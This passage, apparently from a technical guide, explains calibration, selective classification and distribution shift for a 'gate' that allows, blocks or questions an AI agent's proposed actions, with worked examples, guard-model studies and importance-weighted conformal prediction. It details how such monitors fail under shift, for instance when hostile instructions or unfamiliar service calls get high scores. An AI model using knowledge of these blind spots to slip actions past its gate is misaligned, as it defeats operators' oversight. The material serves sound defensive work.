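5. Adjust the selector, a small neural network that gives each case a score between 0 and 1, to reduce a training loss on those four sets. Repeat from step 3.
6. Choose the threshold on the selector's score so that it accepts the required share of a separate set of unlabelled cases.

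*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) explains that the selector receives the scores for unusual cases because a classifier's probabilities may be less well calibrated on inputs far from its training data. The alterations apply to whole sets of cases because the selector has to work when the distribution changes, and a single case doesn't have a distribution.

The last step sets the threshold and needs no labels. With 1,000 unlabelled actions and a required share of 80%, the threshold is the 800th highest score. Fisch and colleagues prove that the true share accepted falls short of the target by more than ε with probability at most *e*^(−2*n*ε²), where *n* is the number of unlabelled cases. For 1,000 cases, the chance of accepting less than 75% is at most 0.7%. The bound holds only if the unlabelled cases come from the distribution on which the selector will run, so the researchers recommend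 taking them from deployment if possible.

### What the training loss penalises

The loss in step 5 builds on the *maximum mean calibration error* (MMCE), a measure from 2018 that compares cases in pairs and so needs no bins. For each pair, it multiplies the two cases' differences *Y* − *p* and weights the product by a *kernel*, a function that is largest when the two probabilities are similar. If the classifier is calibrated, positive and negative differences cancel and the measure is 0.

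Fisch and colleagues define a selective version that is 0 only if the accepted cases are calibrated. But it contains the true frequency for each output, which is hard to estimate during training, so they minimise an upper bound instead:

loss = √[(λ₁/*n*²) Σᵢⱼ (*Y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)² (*Y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)² *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ *k*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)] − (λ₂/*n*) Σᵢ ln *s*ᵢ

Here *s* is the selector's score, *k* is the kernel, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms. The first term is large if the selector gives high scores to pairs of cases whose probabilities are similar and both far from their labels. The second term grows as scores approach 0, which stops the selector from rejecting everything.

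The squares in the first term prevent positive and negative differences from cancelling, so the loss also penalises cases whose labels are uncertain but whose probabilities are accurate. In the example above, the average squared difference is 0.24 for the document edit, with *p* = 0.60, and 0.23 for the record update, with *p* = 0.95 and a true chance of 0.75. The loss therefore slightly favours accepting the update, even though its probability is unreliable. Without the squares, the average difference would be 0 for the edit and −0.2 for the update, correctly showing that only the update's probability is inaccurate. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* describes a selective loss that becomes the ordinary MMCE when the selector accepts every case, so differences can cancel in that version.

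The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained selector rejects the right cases, and the argument for the method depends on its experimental results.

### Tests on images and lung scans

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers. Each time, they trained the selector on simulated shifts and evaluated it on different shifts.

| Test | Classifier | Simulated shifts in training | Test data |
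|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Sorts small images into 10 categories | Random combinations of image edits, such as rotation and contrast | 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five strengths |
| ImageNet-C | Sorts photographs into 1,000 categories | The same image edits | Many of the same corruptions |
| Lung cancer | Estimates the risk of cancer within six years of a CT scan | Changes in the weight of each of 33 hospitals, using 6,282 scans | 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital |

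They compared the selector with accepting every case, accepting the cases the classifier was most confident about, and accepting the least unusual cases according to each of three scores. For every method, they plotted the selective calibration error against the share of cases accepted, from 5% upwards, and computed the area under the curve. They trained the selector five times and resampled the test data five times, which gave 25 results per task.

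With the *q* = 2 version of the error, the trained selector reduced this area by 18–25% compared with typical baselines such as confidence. A reduction of this size would lower an average error of 0.10 to between 0.075 and 0.082. The selector's error was the lowest, or close to the lowest, whatever share of cases it accepted. Selecting by some of the scores for unusual cases gave a higher error than accepting every case, so rejecting unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make the remaining probabilities reliable.

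Fisch and colleagues also tested their method on CIFAR-10-C with parts of it removed. A selector trained without simulated shifts still improved calibration moderately on the corrupted images. Adding the shifts improved it much more, and concentrating on the four worst sets helped only a little. Most of the effort in building a gate should therefore go into simulating realistic shifts, but changing an agent's actions without changing their labels is much harder than rotating a photograph. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the choice of simulated shifts and that image edits don't carry over to other kinds of data.

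The lung cancer result is the closest to a real deployment but the least certain. The training and test sets were much smaller than those for the image tasks, and reweighting the 33 hospitals can only simulate differences that already exist among them. Some patients lacked six years of records, and the researchers counted anyone without a documented diagnosis as free of cancer. An earlier draft of *Calibrated Selective Classification* said that the selector substantially outperformed every baseline on this task, but the published version says only that it improved on them.

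In all three tests, the researchers set the threshold using the test inputs without their labels, so the selector accepted exactly the intended share of the shifted data. A gate with no recorded actions from a new domain would have to use an old threshold there, and could accept far more or far fewer cases than planned.

Better calibration didn't always mean fewer errors. According to the published version, the cases the selector accepted on ImageNet-C were the best calibrated but not the most accurate. On the other two tasks, its accuracy was close to the best.

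### Selecting and recalibrating together

A selector can accept or reject a probability but can't correct it. In 2024, researchers proposed *selective recalibration*, which trains a selector together with a recalibration method that corrects the probabilities, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling.

The example with familiar and new services shows why the order matters if developers correct probabilities and select cases separately. Suppose they first correct the probabilities on all the data. Among actions with *p* = 0.95, the true chance is 0.95 for the 70% on familiar services and 0.75 for the 30% on new ones, which averages 0.89. The correction therefore lowers 0.95 to 0.89. If the selector then accepts only actions on familiar services, the corrected probability is 0.06 too low, and the gate asks needless questions.

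Training the selector first can also go wrong. Suppose it must accept at least 60% of actions, but *p* is accurate for only 40% and is 0.2 too high for the other 60%. A selector trained to accept actions with accurate probabilities would accept the 40%, then have to add at least another 20% from the rest. No single correction would then work for both groups. Joint training could find the better solution of accepting only the actions whose *p* is too high and lowering each *p* by 0.2.

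In tests on medical diagnosis and image classification, selective recalibration consistently had a lower calibration error than a wide range of selection and recalibration methods. Like any recalibration method, it can fail on a new domain.

### Later work

*Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (Huang, Park and Simeone, 2024) changes the classifier and adds a selector. The classifier averages the predictions of many plausible versions of a neural network. Huang and colleagues penalised miscalibration during training and also trained the classifier to have low confidence on unfamiliar images. This can make it too cautious about familiar ones, so the selector rejects inputs whose calibration has probably suffered. The full combination had the best results on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but only when it rejected enough inputs.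 They also warn that choosing the most confident cases can worsen calibration, because it favours cases on which the classifier is overconfident.

Researchers have also trained selectors for language models, though usually to find correct answers rather than accurate probabilities. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) kept the answering model fixed and compared a trained selector with a filter on calibrated confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the selector answered more questions on average and had a lower selective risk. The experiment did not establish a benefit on NQ-Open, so a selector's advantage may not carry over even to another set of factual questions.

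*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares average confidence with accuracy separately for accepted and rejected answers, at abstention rates from 5% to 90%. This is a weaker test than selective calibration, because overconfident and underconfident answers within the accepted set can cancel out. But it needs no bins, so developers of a gate could use it when they have too few labels for a reliability diagram.

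### Using the selector in a gate

Fisch and colleagues note that a classifier can still make a prediction when the selector rejects its probability, as long as it withholds the probability or marks it as unreliable. A gate can't set the probability aside in this way because its decision depends on *p*, so it should normally ask about rejected actions unless a fixed rule already blocks them.

The cost thresholds still apply to the actions that the selector accepts. With the earlier costs of 50 for a false allow, 5 for a false block and 1 for a question, the gate allows an action when *p* is at least 0.98 and blocks it when *p* is at most 0.20. The document edit with *p* = 0.60 has an accurate probability, but the gate should still ask about it, because allowing it would cost 20 on average and blocking it would cost 3, while asking costs 1. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) likewise combines a confidence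 estimate with a rule that minimises expected cost.

The selector is most useful for actions that the gate would otherwise allow. Suppose the gate outputs 0.99 for 1,000 actions. The selector accepts 800, of which 8 are harmful, and rejects the other 200, of which 20 are harmful.

| Policy | Harmful actions allowed | Questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all 1,000 | 28 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Ask about all 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
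| Allow the accepted 800, ask about the other 200 | 8 | 200 | 600 |

These figures assume that the person always answers correctly. The selector saves money here because it separates the actions for which 0.99 is accurate from those for which the true chance is 0.90.

Fisch and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of actions that the selector accepts. The gate's coverage, the share it decides without asking, is smaller because the gate also asks about accepted actions with a *p* between 0.20 and 0.98. If the selector accepts 800 of 1,000 actions and 150 of those fall in that range, the gate decides 650 without asking.

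A selector trained to reduce average calibration error may reject mainly actions that the gate would ask about anyway. Developers could counter this by giving more weight in training to actions near or above the allow threshold.

### Hard groups

A selector can reach a low error by rejecting every case from a group that the classifier handles badly. Suppose payments make up 100 of 1,000 actions and the classifier's probabilities for them are unreliable. A selector that must accept at least 90% of actions can reject all the payments and accept everything else. The reported error may then be close to zero, even though the gate can't decide any payments. Asking about all of them may be the right policy, but the operator should know that the error was measured only on the other actions.

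Selecting by confidence can also discard the hard cases. In the lung cancer test, it accepted mainly patients with a very low estimated risk, and a disproportionate number of those it rejected went on to develop cancer. The classifier therefore made no prediction for many of the patients who most needed one. The selector trained for calibration rejected relatively fewer of these patients, and the estimated risks of those it accepted were distributed much more like those of all patients. This is good evidence that selective calibration does not always discard the hard cases. But it compares patients by outcome, and Fisch and colleagues did not study differences between subpopulations.

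The selector can also accept a group whose probabilities are unreliable. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.90 for every action, the errors for coding and email cancel only if the selector accepts both. Training on the pooled error would therefore favour accepting both, which hides the error in each group.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) proposes a stricter test that requires high accuracy among accepted cases for each predicted label and for each true label. Suppose a gate decides 1,000 actions, of which 960 are acceptable and 40 are harmful. It allows all the acceptable actions and half the harmful ones. About 98% of the actions it allows are acceptable, and all the actions it blocks are harmful, but its accuracy on harmful actions is only 50%, so it fails a 95% requirement. A classifier could pass by declining to decide every case, so the best passing classifier is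 the one that declines the fewest.

Developers can prevent a selector from rejecting a whole group by setting a minimum share of each group that it must accept. They can choose a separate threshold for payments using only unlabelled payments. But if the gate's probabilities are unreliable for most payments, a lower threshold will make the selector accept some of the unreliable ones, and developers will need labelled payments to measure the resulting error.

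## What covariate shift does to calibration and to abstention

Payments made up a tenth of the actions in the last example. If the company later asks the agent to pay its suppliers, payments may make up half. The gate and each payment's chance of being acceptable stay the same, but the gate's probabilities can become miscalibrated and its error rate can rise.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *X* be everything the gate receives about a proposed action. As before, *Y* is 1 if the action is acceptable and 0 if it is harmful. The joint distribution of *X* and *Y* factors in two ways:

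P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X* | *Y*)

Covariate, label and conditional shift each change a different factor.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(*X*) | P(*Y* given *X*) | A team starts using its coding agent for deployment work, so the agent proposes more edits to shared configuration files |
| Label | P(*Y*) | P(*X* given *Y*) | Attackers plant more hostile instructions of a familiar kind, so harmful actions become more common but look the same as before |
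| Conditional | P(*Y* given *X*) | P(*X*), in the simplest case | The company forbids direct changes to the main version of the code, so a change that used to be acceptable no longer is |

Label shift also changes the probability of each label given the input. If harmful actions rise from 1% to 5% of the total, the overall odds that an action is acceptable fall from 99:1 to 19:1. An action that had a 0.98 probability of being acceptable had odds of 49:1. Its odds shrink by the same factor, 19/99, to about 9.4:1, a probability of 0.90. A gate that still outputs 0.98 for this action understates the risk of allowing it by a factor of almost five.

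Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift depends on what the gate receives. If the gate's input includes the company's written rules, the ban on direct changes alters that input, and the probability of each label given the full input can stay the same. If the input leaves out the rules, the same input now has a different label, and training or calibrating more carefully on the old labelled cases would not have prepared the gate for it.

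*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) uses "label shift" differently, for inputs whose true class is not among the classifier's classes, such as a photograph of an animal for which it has no label. Heng and Soh call this "semantic shift". This kind of shift matters less for a gate with two labels, because a call to an unfamiliar service is still either acceptable or harmful.

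### Why calibration breaks when the label probabilities don't

Covariate shift leaves P(*Y* | *X*) unchanged, so it might seem unable to affect calibration. But calibration concerns the probability of a label given the gate's score, and many different inputs can have the same score. For a score *v*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *p* = *v*) = Σₓ P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) × P(*x* | *p* = *v*)

The sum runs over all inputs *x* that score *v*. Covariate shift doesn't affect the first factor, the chance that each input is acceptable, but it can change the second factor, how common each input is among cases with that score.

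For example, a coding agent edits files in its own project and shared configuration files, which other teams' programs read. The project edits are acceptable 99% of the time, and the shared-configuration edits 79% of the time. The gate doesn't distinguish them and outputs 0.95 for both. Project edits made up 80% of the calibration set, but they make up only 30% of edits after the team takes on deployment work.

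| Mix of 1,000 edits | Acceptable project edits | Acceptable shared edits | Acceptable in total | Harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 project, 200 shared | 792 | 158 | 950 | 50 |
| 300 project, 700 shared | 297 | 553 | 850 | 150 |

The score of 0.95 is correct for the 80/20 mix but 0.10 too high for the 30/70 mix. If the gate allows all of these edits, the share of harmful ones rises from 5% to 15%, although neither kind of edit has become more likely to be harmful.

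If a false allow has a loss of 10 and a question has a loss of 1, the allow threshold is 0.90, so the gate allows every edit. The average loss per edit is 0.5 in the 80/20 mix and 1.5 in the 30/70 mix, where asking about every edit would have reduced it to 1. The harmful share is 1% plus 20% times the share of shared-configuration edits, so allowing every edit has a higher average loss than asking when shared-configuration edits exceed 45% of the mix.

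The pooled average hid bad decisions even before the shift, as in the earlier example of a coding agent and an email agent. Allowing a shared-configuration edit leads to an average loss of 2.1, more than twice the loss from asking a question. Here both kinds of edit come from one agent working for one team, so the developers would see the problem only if they thought to split the edits by file location.

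A certificate fails here too, as it did when the company connected its agent to a payment service. If 50 of 1,000 allowed edits are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 6.3%, less than half the rate of harmful edits among allowed ones in the 30/70 mix.

### When calibration survives

A score stays calibrated under any covariate shift if it equals the true probability for every input. This condition is known as individual calibration. In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) place it at the strict end of a range, after calibration on average and calibration for groups.

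A gate that met the condition would output 0.99 for project edits and 0.79 for shared-configuration edits. With a threshold of 0.90, it would allow the project edits and ask about the others, and 1% of the allowed edits would be harmful in either mix. The shift would still raise the number of questions from 200 to 700 per thousand edits. Few gates are likely to come close to meeting this condition, because it requires the gate to use every feature that affects the label, including features that were too rare in the training data to learn from.

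Calibration also survives if the mix changes only between scores. Suppose the agent also reads files, and the gate outputs 0.995 for these reads, which is accurate. The edits keep their 80/20 mix, so 0.95 is accurate for them too. What changes is the number of reads relative to edits:

| Mix of 2,000 actions | Harmful reads | Harmful edits | Harmful share of all allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 reads, 200 edits | 9 | 10 | 0.95% |
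| 1,000 reads, 1,000 edits | 5 | 50 | 2.75% |

Both scores are still calibrated, but a gate that allows both kinds of action now exceeds a 1% limit on harmful actions. A threshold derived from costs avoids this problem because it compares the cost of allowing an action with the cost of asking about it. It stays right as long as *p* is right, however many other actions the agent proposes.

### What a change in the ECE means

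If a gate is miscalibrated at some scores, its expected calibration error (ECE) can change when the frequency of those scores changes, even if each score is as accurate as before. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic give an example with two inputs. The classifier outputs 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, but the true probability is 0.5 for both, so the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. If 10% of cases get a score of 0.3, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11. If 90% do, the ECE is 0.19.

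They also ran a simulation in which each input is a number *x* between −1 and 1. The true probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), but the classifier outputs 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁵ˣ), which is too extreme. At *x* = 0 both are 0.5, but at *x* = 0.5 the output is 0.92 and the true probability is 0.62. They moved the centre of the input distribution from −1 to 1 and drew 1,000 cases at each position. The ECE changed markedly as the centre moved. Each *x* gives a different output, so inputs with different true probabilities never share a score, and the shift can only change how many cases have each score.

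Moskvichev and Sejdinovic propose a different measure, the conditional kernel calibration error, which depends less on how common each output is. It stayed constant in the simulation and was largely stable when they made ImageNet photographs up to 50% brighter or darker. They had expected the ImageNet result because they assumed that the relation between output and label would stay the same. That assumption holds in the simulation but can fail elsewhere. An image classifier can give many different photographs the same probabilities, just as the gate gives two kinds of edit the same score, and the relation between output and label then depends on the mix of photographs.

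A gate's developers can find out which kind of change has happened by comparing the gap in each bin before and after the shift. If the gaps are the same and only the counts differ, a correction fitted on the old labels still works. In the two-input example, replacing both 0.3 and 0.6 with 0.5 gives an ECE of 0 in any mix. If a gap has changed, as it did from 0 to 0.10 for the edits, that correction is out of date, and the developers need either new labels or a way to reweight the old ones. Wide bins can make the two cases hard to distinguish, because scores with different gaps may share a bin.

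### Calibration measured on shifted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that temperature scaling works on data like the calibration set but often fails under even moderate shift. Newer models have the same problem.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on four sets of satellite and aerial photographs. They trained a simple classifier on top of each network, fitted its temperature on 400 clean photographs, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths to the test photographs. These changes are covariate shift only if the photograph still contains enough information to determine the label, which is doubtful under the thickest cloud.

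On clean photographs, average accuracy was 84% and average ECE was below 0.04. Under medium-strength cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and ECE rose to 0.400 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.241 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Temperature scaling did not reduce either figure, giving 0.403 and 0.251. Almost all the classifiers were overconfident because their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Motion blur of the same strength did less damage, and 13 of the 16 networks kept an ECE below 0.2.

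Choosing the network that was best calibrated on clean photographs didn't help under medium cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the networks by ECE in both conditions and found a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Averaging five classifiers reduced the ECE somewhat under medium cloud, but for one network it made the ECE worse under the thickest cloud. A probabilistic classifier (a Gaussian process) roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, but its ECE on clean photographs was 0.108 instead of 0.036.

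Language models show a similar pattern. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other sets. They also tested their training method, EUA-Cal, which keeps the model's predictions close to those from an early stage of training, before it becomes overconfident.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, EUA-Cal |
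|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.81% | 6.54% | 1.67% |
| SciQ | 92.43% | 6.72% | 2.50% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.81% | 18.25% | 9.25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.07% | 25.42% | 12.48% |

With ordinary training, ECE barely changed on SciQ, where accuracy also held up. On the other two sets, ECE rose almost as much as accuracy fell. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is between 97% and 99.4% on all four sets. The model was therefore about as confident where its accuracy was 72% as where it was 93%.

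EUA-Cal roughly halved the ECE on the two hardest sets, but its ECE was still more than seven times as high on CommonsenseQA as on ARC-Easy. A low ECE on familiar data therefore does not reliably predict the ECE on other data, even for a method designed to prevent overconfidence.

The experiment closest to a gate is *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026). It addresses the problem that privacy rules can prevent a company from reading, and therefore labelling, its users' inputs. The researchers took three guard models that flag harmful prompts and attacks, and trained separate *correctness models* to estimate the probability that a guard's decision is right. A correctness model receives the guard's decision and either the prompt or a numerical representation of it. The researchers tested on each of 13 public data sets in turn, leaving that set out of training.

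They computed the ECE on each held-out set with ten equal-width bins, then averaged over the sets. The table gives five of the fifteen combinations.

| Guard | Correctness model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | Phi-4 | 0.206 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Phi-4 | 0.216 | 0.732 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | Phi-4 | 0.230 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.298 | 0.554 |
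| Granite Guardian 2B | Small network on privacy-protected fingerprints | 0.354 | 0.566 |

Phi-4 had the lowest ECE of the fifteen, 0.206, a gap of about 20 percentage points between stated and observed correctness. A correctness model that always output 1 for the same guard would have an ECE of 0.307, so Phi-4 removed about a third of the error. Faulkner and colleagues describe the AUROC as high throughout. That is fair for Phi-4, whose AUROC exceeds 0.7 with every guard, but a value of 0.554 is hardly better than chance.

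These figures don't show how much of the miscalibration comes from the shift, because the researchers give no ECE for data like the training sets. The held-out sets also differ in more than their inputs. AdvBench consists of harmful prompts and OpenOrca of benign ones, which is a large label shift. Each set's creators also had their own idea of what counts as an attack, which can amount to conditional shift. The test therefore doesn't isolate covariate shift, though it is realistic, since a new deployment would probably combine all three shifts.

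### Abstention measured on shifted data

A classifier with poorly calibrated probabilities can still abstain well if it gives its errors lower scores than its correct decisions. In 2020, researchers studied abstention in question answering by testing a model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Liang and colleagues extended the test to images, using EVA, a classifier that labels about 89% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. They measured its coverage and selective risk on mixtures of ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted versions of them, and photographs of things outside EVA's 1,000 classes.

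When ordinary photographs were mixed with photographs from outside the known classes, the error rate for most confidence scores, including the top probability, rose sharply as coverage approached zero, although a stricter threshold should lower it. It nearly reached the error rate of deciding every case, so some of the classifier's most confident answers were about photographs it could not label correctly. The exceptions were two versions of the margin between the leading classes and a score based on the distance to the nearest training cases.

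A small simulation by Liang and colleagues suggests why the margin can stay effective under moderate covariate shift. They placed four classes of points on a plane and used each score to reject 20% of them. The margin rejected points near the boundaries between classes, while the top probability rejected points near the centre of the plane and kept some that lay on a boundary. When they moved every point by a small random amount, most of the new errors were still close to a boundary, where the margin could reject them. After large random moves, the classes were thoroughly mixed and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. An agent's actions don't have such a simple geometry, but the same reasoning applies to small changes, such as a new folder name in an otherwise familiar command.

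Heng and Soh measured ranking under covariate shift with a classifier based on CLIP, a model that can match photographs to any list of labels. They compared ordinary ImageNet photographs with a mixture of ordinary and corrupted ones, and reported the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) in two forms. The normalised form takes account of how many errors the classifier makes:

normalised AURC = (AURC − best possible AURC) / (error rate − best possible AURC)

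Normalised AURC is 0 if every error ranks below every correct answer and 1 if the ranking is random. The earlier example of 100 cases had an AURC of 0.037, a best possible value of 0.005 and an error rate of 0.10, so its normalised AURC is about 0.34.

| Confidence score | AURC, ordinary | AURC, mixture | Normalised, ordinary | Normalised, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin combined with distances | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
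| Margin | 0.048 | 0.126 | 0.246 | 0.226 |
| Top probability | 0.091 | 0.151 | 0.542 | 0.328 |
| Energy | 0.142 | 0.492 | 0.901 | 1.59 |

The score in the top row combines the margin with Heng and Soh's distance-based score, described earlier. Its normalised AURC hardly changed, so it ranked the mixture about as well as the ordinary photographs, but its plain AURC almost tripled because the classifier made more errors. Together, the two measures imply that the overall error rate roughly doubled, from about 16% to 33%. An operator who kept the same coverage would therefore have had many more errors among the decided cases, although the ranking was about as good.

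The choice of score mattered a great deal. Energy was only slightly better than random on ordinary photographs and much worse than random on the mixture, where rejecting the cases with the worst energy scores would have raised the error rate. On Amazon reviews, all the scores got only slightly worse when the shift was to different users. The best score's normalised AURC rose from 0.354 to 0.387.

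In CorrectGuard, the guards made the wrong security decision in roughly 31% to 42% of cases on average across the data sets. Accepting only the decisions that a correctness model scored highest reduced the error rate to 10% while keeping 24% to 36% of decisions, depending on the guard. At an error rate of 15%, the best models kept 37.5% to 52%.

Faulkner and colleagues found these operating points using the labels of the held-out data. A company that can't read its users' inputs has no such labels, so it would know that a good threshold exists but not what it is. The researchers also pooled all 13 held-out sets before drawing the curves, so with an overall error rate of 10%, the rate on a single set could be much higher.

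Their fingerprint-based model protects privacy by reducing each prompt to a noisy string of bits. Its ranking lowered the AURC by 18% to 35% compared with no ranking, but at an error rate of 10% it kept fewer than 2% of two guards' decisions. The ranking was informative on average, but too many errors had high scores. A gate allows the actions at the top of its ranking, so its developers should check the error rate there and not rely on the AURC or AUROC alone.

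In Lehmann and colleagues' experiment, the ranking itself got worse under cloud. On clean photographs, leaving out the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy on the rest, but the improvement shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened. The excess AURC, which is the AURC minus its best possible value, rose from 0.038 on clean photographs to 0.187 under medium cloud and 0.201 under the thickest. Some of that rise reflects the larger number of errors. A rough conversion to the normalised form, using the average accuracies, gives about 0.26, 0.5 and 0.7, so the ranking also moved much closer to random.

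Lehmann and colleagues attribute the failure to confident errors. In about 10% of cases across the corrupted photographs, the network's internal representation changed greatly and the network gave a wrong answer with over 90% confidence. They suggest basing abstention on the change in the representation instead of the confidence, but did not test this.

### When ranking outlasts calibration

A shift breaks calibration but preserves ranking if it makes actions riskier at every score while leaving higher-scoring actions safer than lower-scoring ones. In the example in the next table, the gate is perfectly calibrated before the shift. The shift then changes the mix of inputs behind each score, which triples the share of harmful actions at every score.

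| Score | Actions | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 6 (1%) | 18 (3%) |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) |

The order of the three groups stays the same, and the AUROC rises from 0.82 to 0.86. But if the gate allows actions that score at least 0.95, the harmful share of allowed actions rises from 2% to 6%. If the operator's limit is 2%, no threshold on these scores can still meet it, because even among the highest-scoring actions, 3% are harmful. The gate would have to ask about every action until the developers improved the scores.

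Ranking fails along with calibration if unfamiliar actions get high scores. Suppose the agent takes the same 1,000 actions as before and also makes 100 calls to a new service. The gate gives these calls a score of 0.99 because they resemble file reads, but 40 of them are harmful. The top group then contains 46 harmful actions out of 700, or 6.6%, compared with 5% in the group below it. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 now increases the harmful share of allowed actions from 6.2% to 6.6%. Liang and colleagues observed the same effect at low coverage.

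The experiments suggest that ranking is best preserved when the shift is moderate and the score reflects how close a case is to a different decision. Heng and Soh's margin-based scores kept their ranking quality when the error rate doubled, while the confidence scores in Lehmann and colleagues' test lost much of theirs when the error rate quadrupled. The size of the shift may not be the only reason for this difference, because the two experiments also used different networks, images and scores.

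Even when scores rank cases well, a fixed threshold keeps its error rate only if the cases above it are, on average, as reliable as they were in the calibration set. A shift can change that average by changing the mix of inputs behind a score, as with the project and shared-configuration edits, or by changing how many cases have each score, as with the file reads. It can also change how many questions the gate asks. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against reading their scores as estimates of accuracy and recommend choosing thresholds from measured error rates at each level of coverage. Those rates have to be measured on the distribution where the gate will run, and a gate that has just moved to a new domain doesn't have them yet.

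## Correcting and monitoring a gate after the inputs change

Developers who move a gate to a new domain have labelled cases from the old one. They can usually log unlabelled actions in the new domain within hours, but a person has to judge each one to label it. How much they can correct the gate without new labels depends on the kind of shift.

| Shift | What the developers need from the new domain | Repair |
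|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Unlabelled actions | Give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new actions |
| Label | The new share of harmful actions | Multiply the odds of every probability by the same factor |
| Conditional | New labels | Recalibrate and choose new thresholds |

### Reweighting the old labels

*Importance weighting* makes old labelled cases stand in for the new mix. Each case counts as

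weight(*x*) = P(*x*) in the new domain / P(*x*) in the old domain

In the earlier example, project edits fell from 80% of edits to 30%, and shared-configuration edits rose from 20% to 70%. Each project edit in the calibration set therefore gets a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and each shared-configuration edit a weight of 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. The 1,000 calibration cases included 792 acceptable project edits and 158 acceptable shared-configuration edits. Their weighted total is 792 × 0.375 + 158 × 3.5 = 850 out of 1,000, so the developers can correct the gate's score from 0.95 to 0.85 without new labels. The corrected score is below the allow threshold of 0.90, so the gate now asks about these edits.

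The correction makes the calibration set less informative, because a few cases carry most of the weight. A common measure is the effective number of cases:

(Σ weights)² / Σ weights² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

The 1,000 cases are now worth about as much as 390 cases from the new mix.

Here the developers can get the weights by counting edits in each folder. For more complicated inputs, they can train a classifier to tell old actions from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of both, the weight is the classifier's odds that an action is new. Among 900 shared-configuration edits in such a pool, 700 would be new and 200 old, which gives odds of 3.5.

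Large weights make the method unstable. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) give this as a reason to look for alternatives in *Expectation Consistency Loss*. If shared-configuration edits had made up only 1% of the calibration set, or 10 of 1,000 cases, each would have a weight of 70. Those ten cases would then carry 70% of the total weight, and the effective number of cases would fall to about 20. If the calibration set contained no such edits, weighting could not correct for their absence.

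The Clopper–Pearson bound counts every case once, so it also doesn't apply to weighted cases. Developers who want a certified threshold can instead keep all 200 shared-configuration edits and a random 10.7% of the project edits (0.375/3.5). That leaves about 286 unweighted cases in the new 30/70 mix, so the bound applies.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Ryan Tibshirani and three colleagues applied the same weights to conformal prediction in 2019. Each calibration case's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new action's. The new action's share is assigned to an infinitely high score. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α.

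In the example of the 1,000 edits, now with α = 10%, the conformal score is 1 minus the probability of the true label. It is 0.05 for the 950 acceptable edits and 0.95 for the 50 harmful ones. Without weights, the cut-off is 0.05, so the prediction set for a new edit is {acceptable} and the gate allows it, although only 85% of edits in the new mix are acceptable.

The acceptable edits have a total weight of 850. A new shared-configuration edit adds 3.5 to the overall weight of 1,000, so the acceptable edits' share is 850/1,003.5, or 84.7%. This is below 90%, so the cut-off rises to 0.95. The set now contains both labels, so the gate asks.

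If the weights are correct, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, on average over the new mix. The method also works sensibly for an action unlike anything in the calibration set. If the new action's weight exceeds a ninth of the calibration cases' total weight (a threshold of about 111 here), it makes up more than 10% of the combined weight. The calibration cases then make up less than 90%, so the set contains both labels.

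### Training on unlabelled deployment data

Dong and colleagues prove that a score's calibration carries over to a new domain exactly when, for every score, the inputs that receive it have the same average true probability in both domains. The two kinds of edit violate this condition, since the average for inputs scored 0.95 falls from 0.95 to 0.85. But the condition can hold even when the inputs change a great deal. In one of their examples, the inputs −1 and 1 both have a score of 0.75 and a true probability of 0.5. The shift makes one of them more common and the other rarer, and the calibration error stays the same.

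They turn the condition into a training penalty, the *Expectation Consistency Loss* (ECL). The developers need labelled data from the old domain and unlabelled data from the new one. They

1. train an extra output layer on the old labels to estimate each input's true probability,
2. sort the inputs from both domains into bins by the classifier's score,
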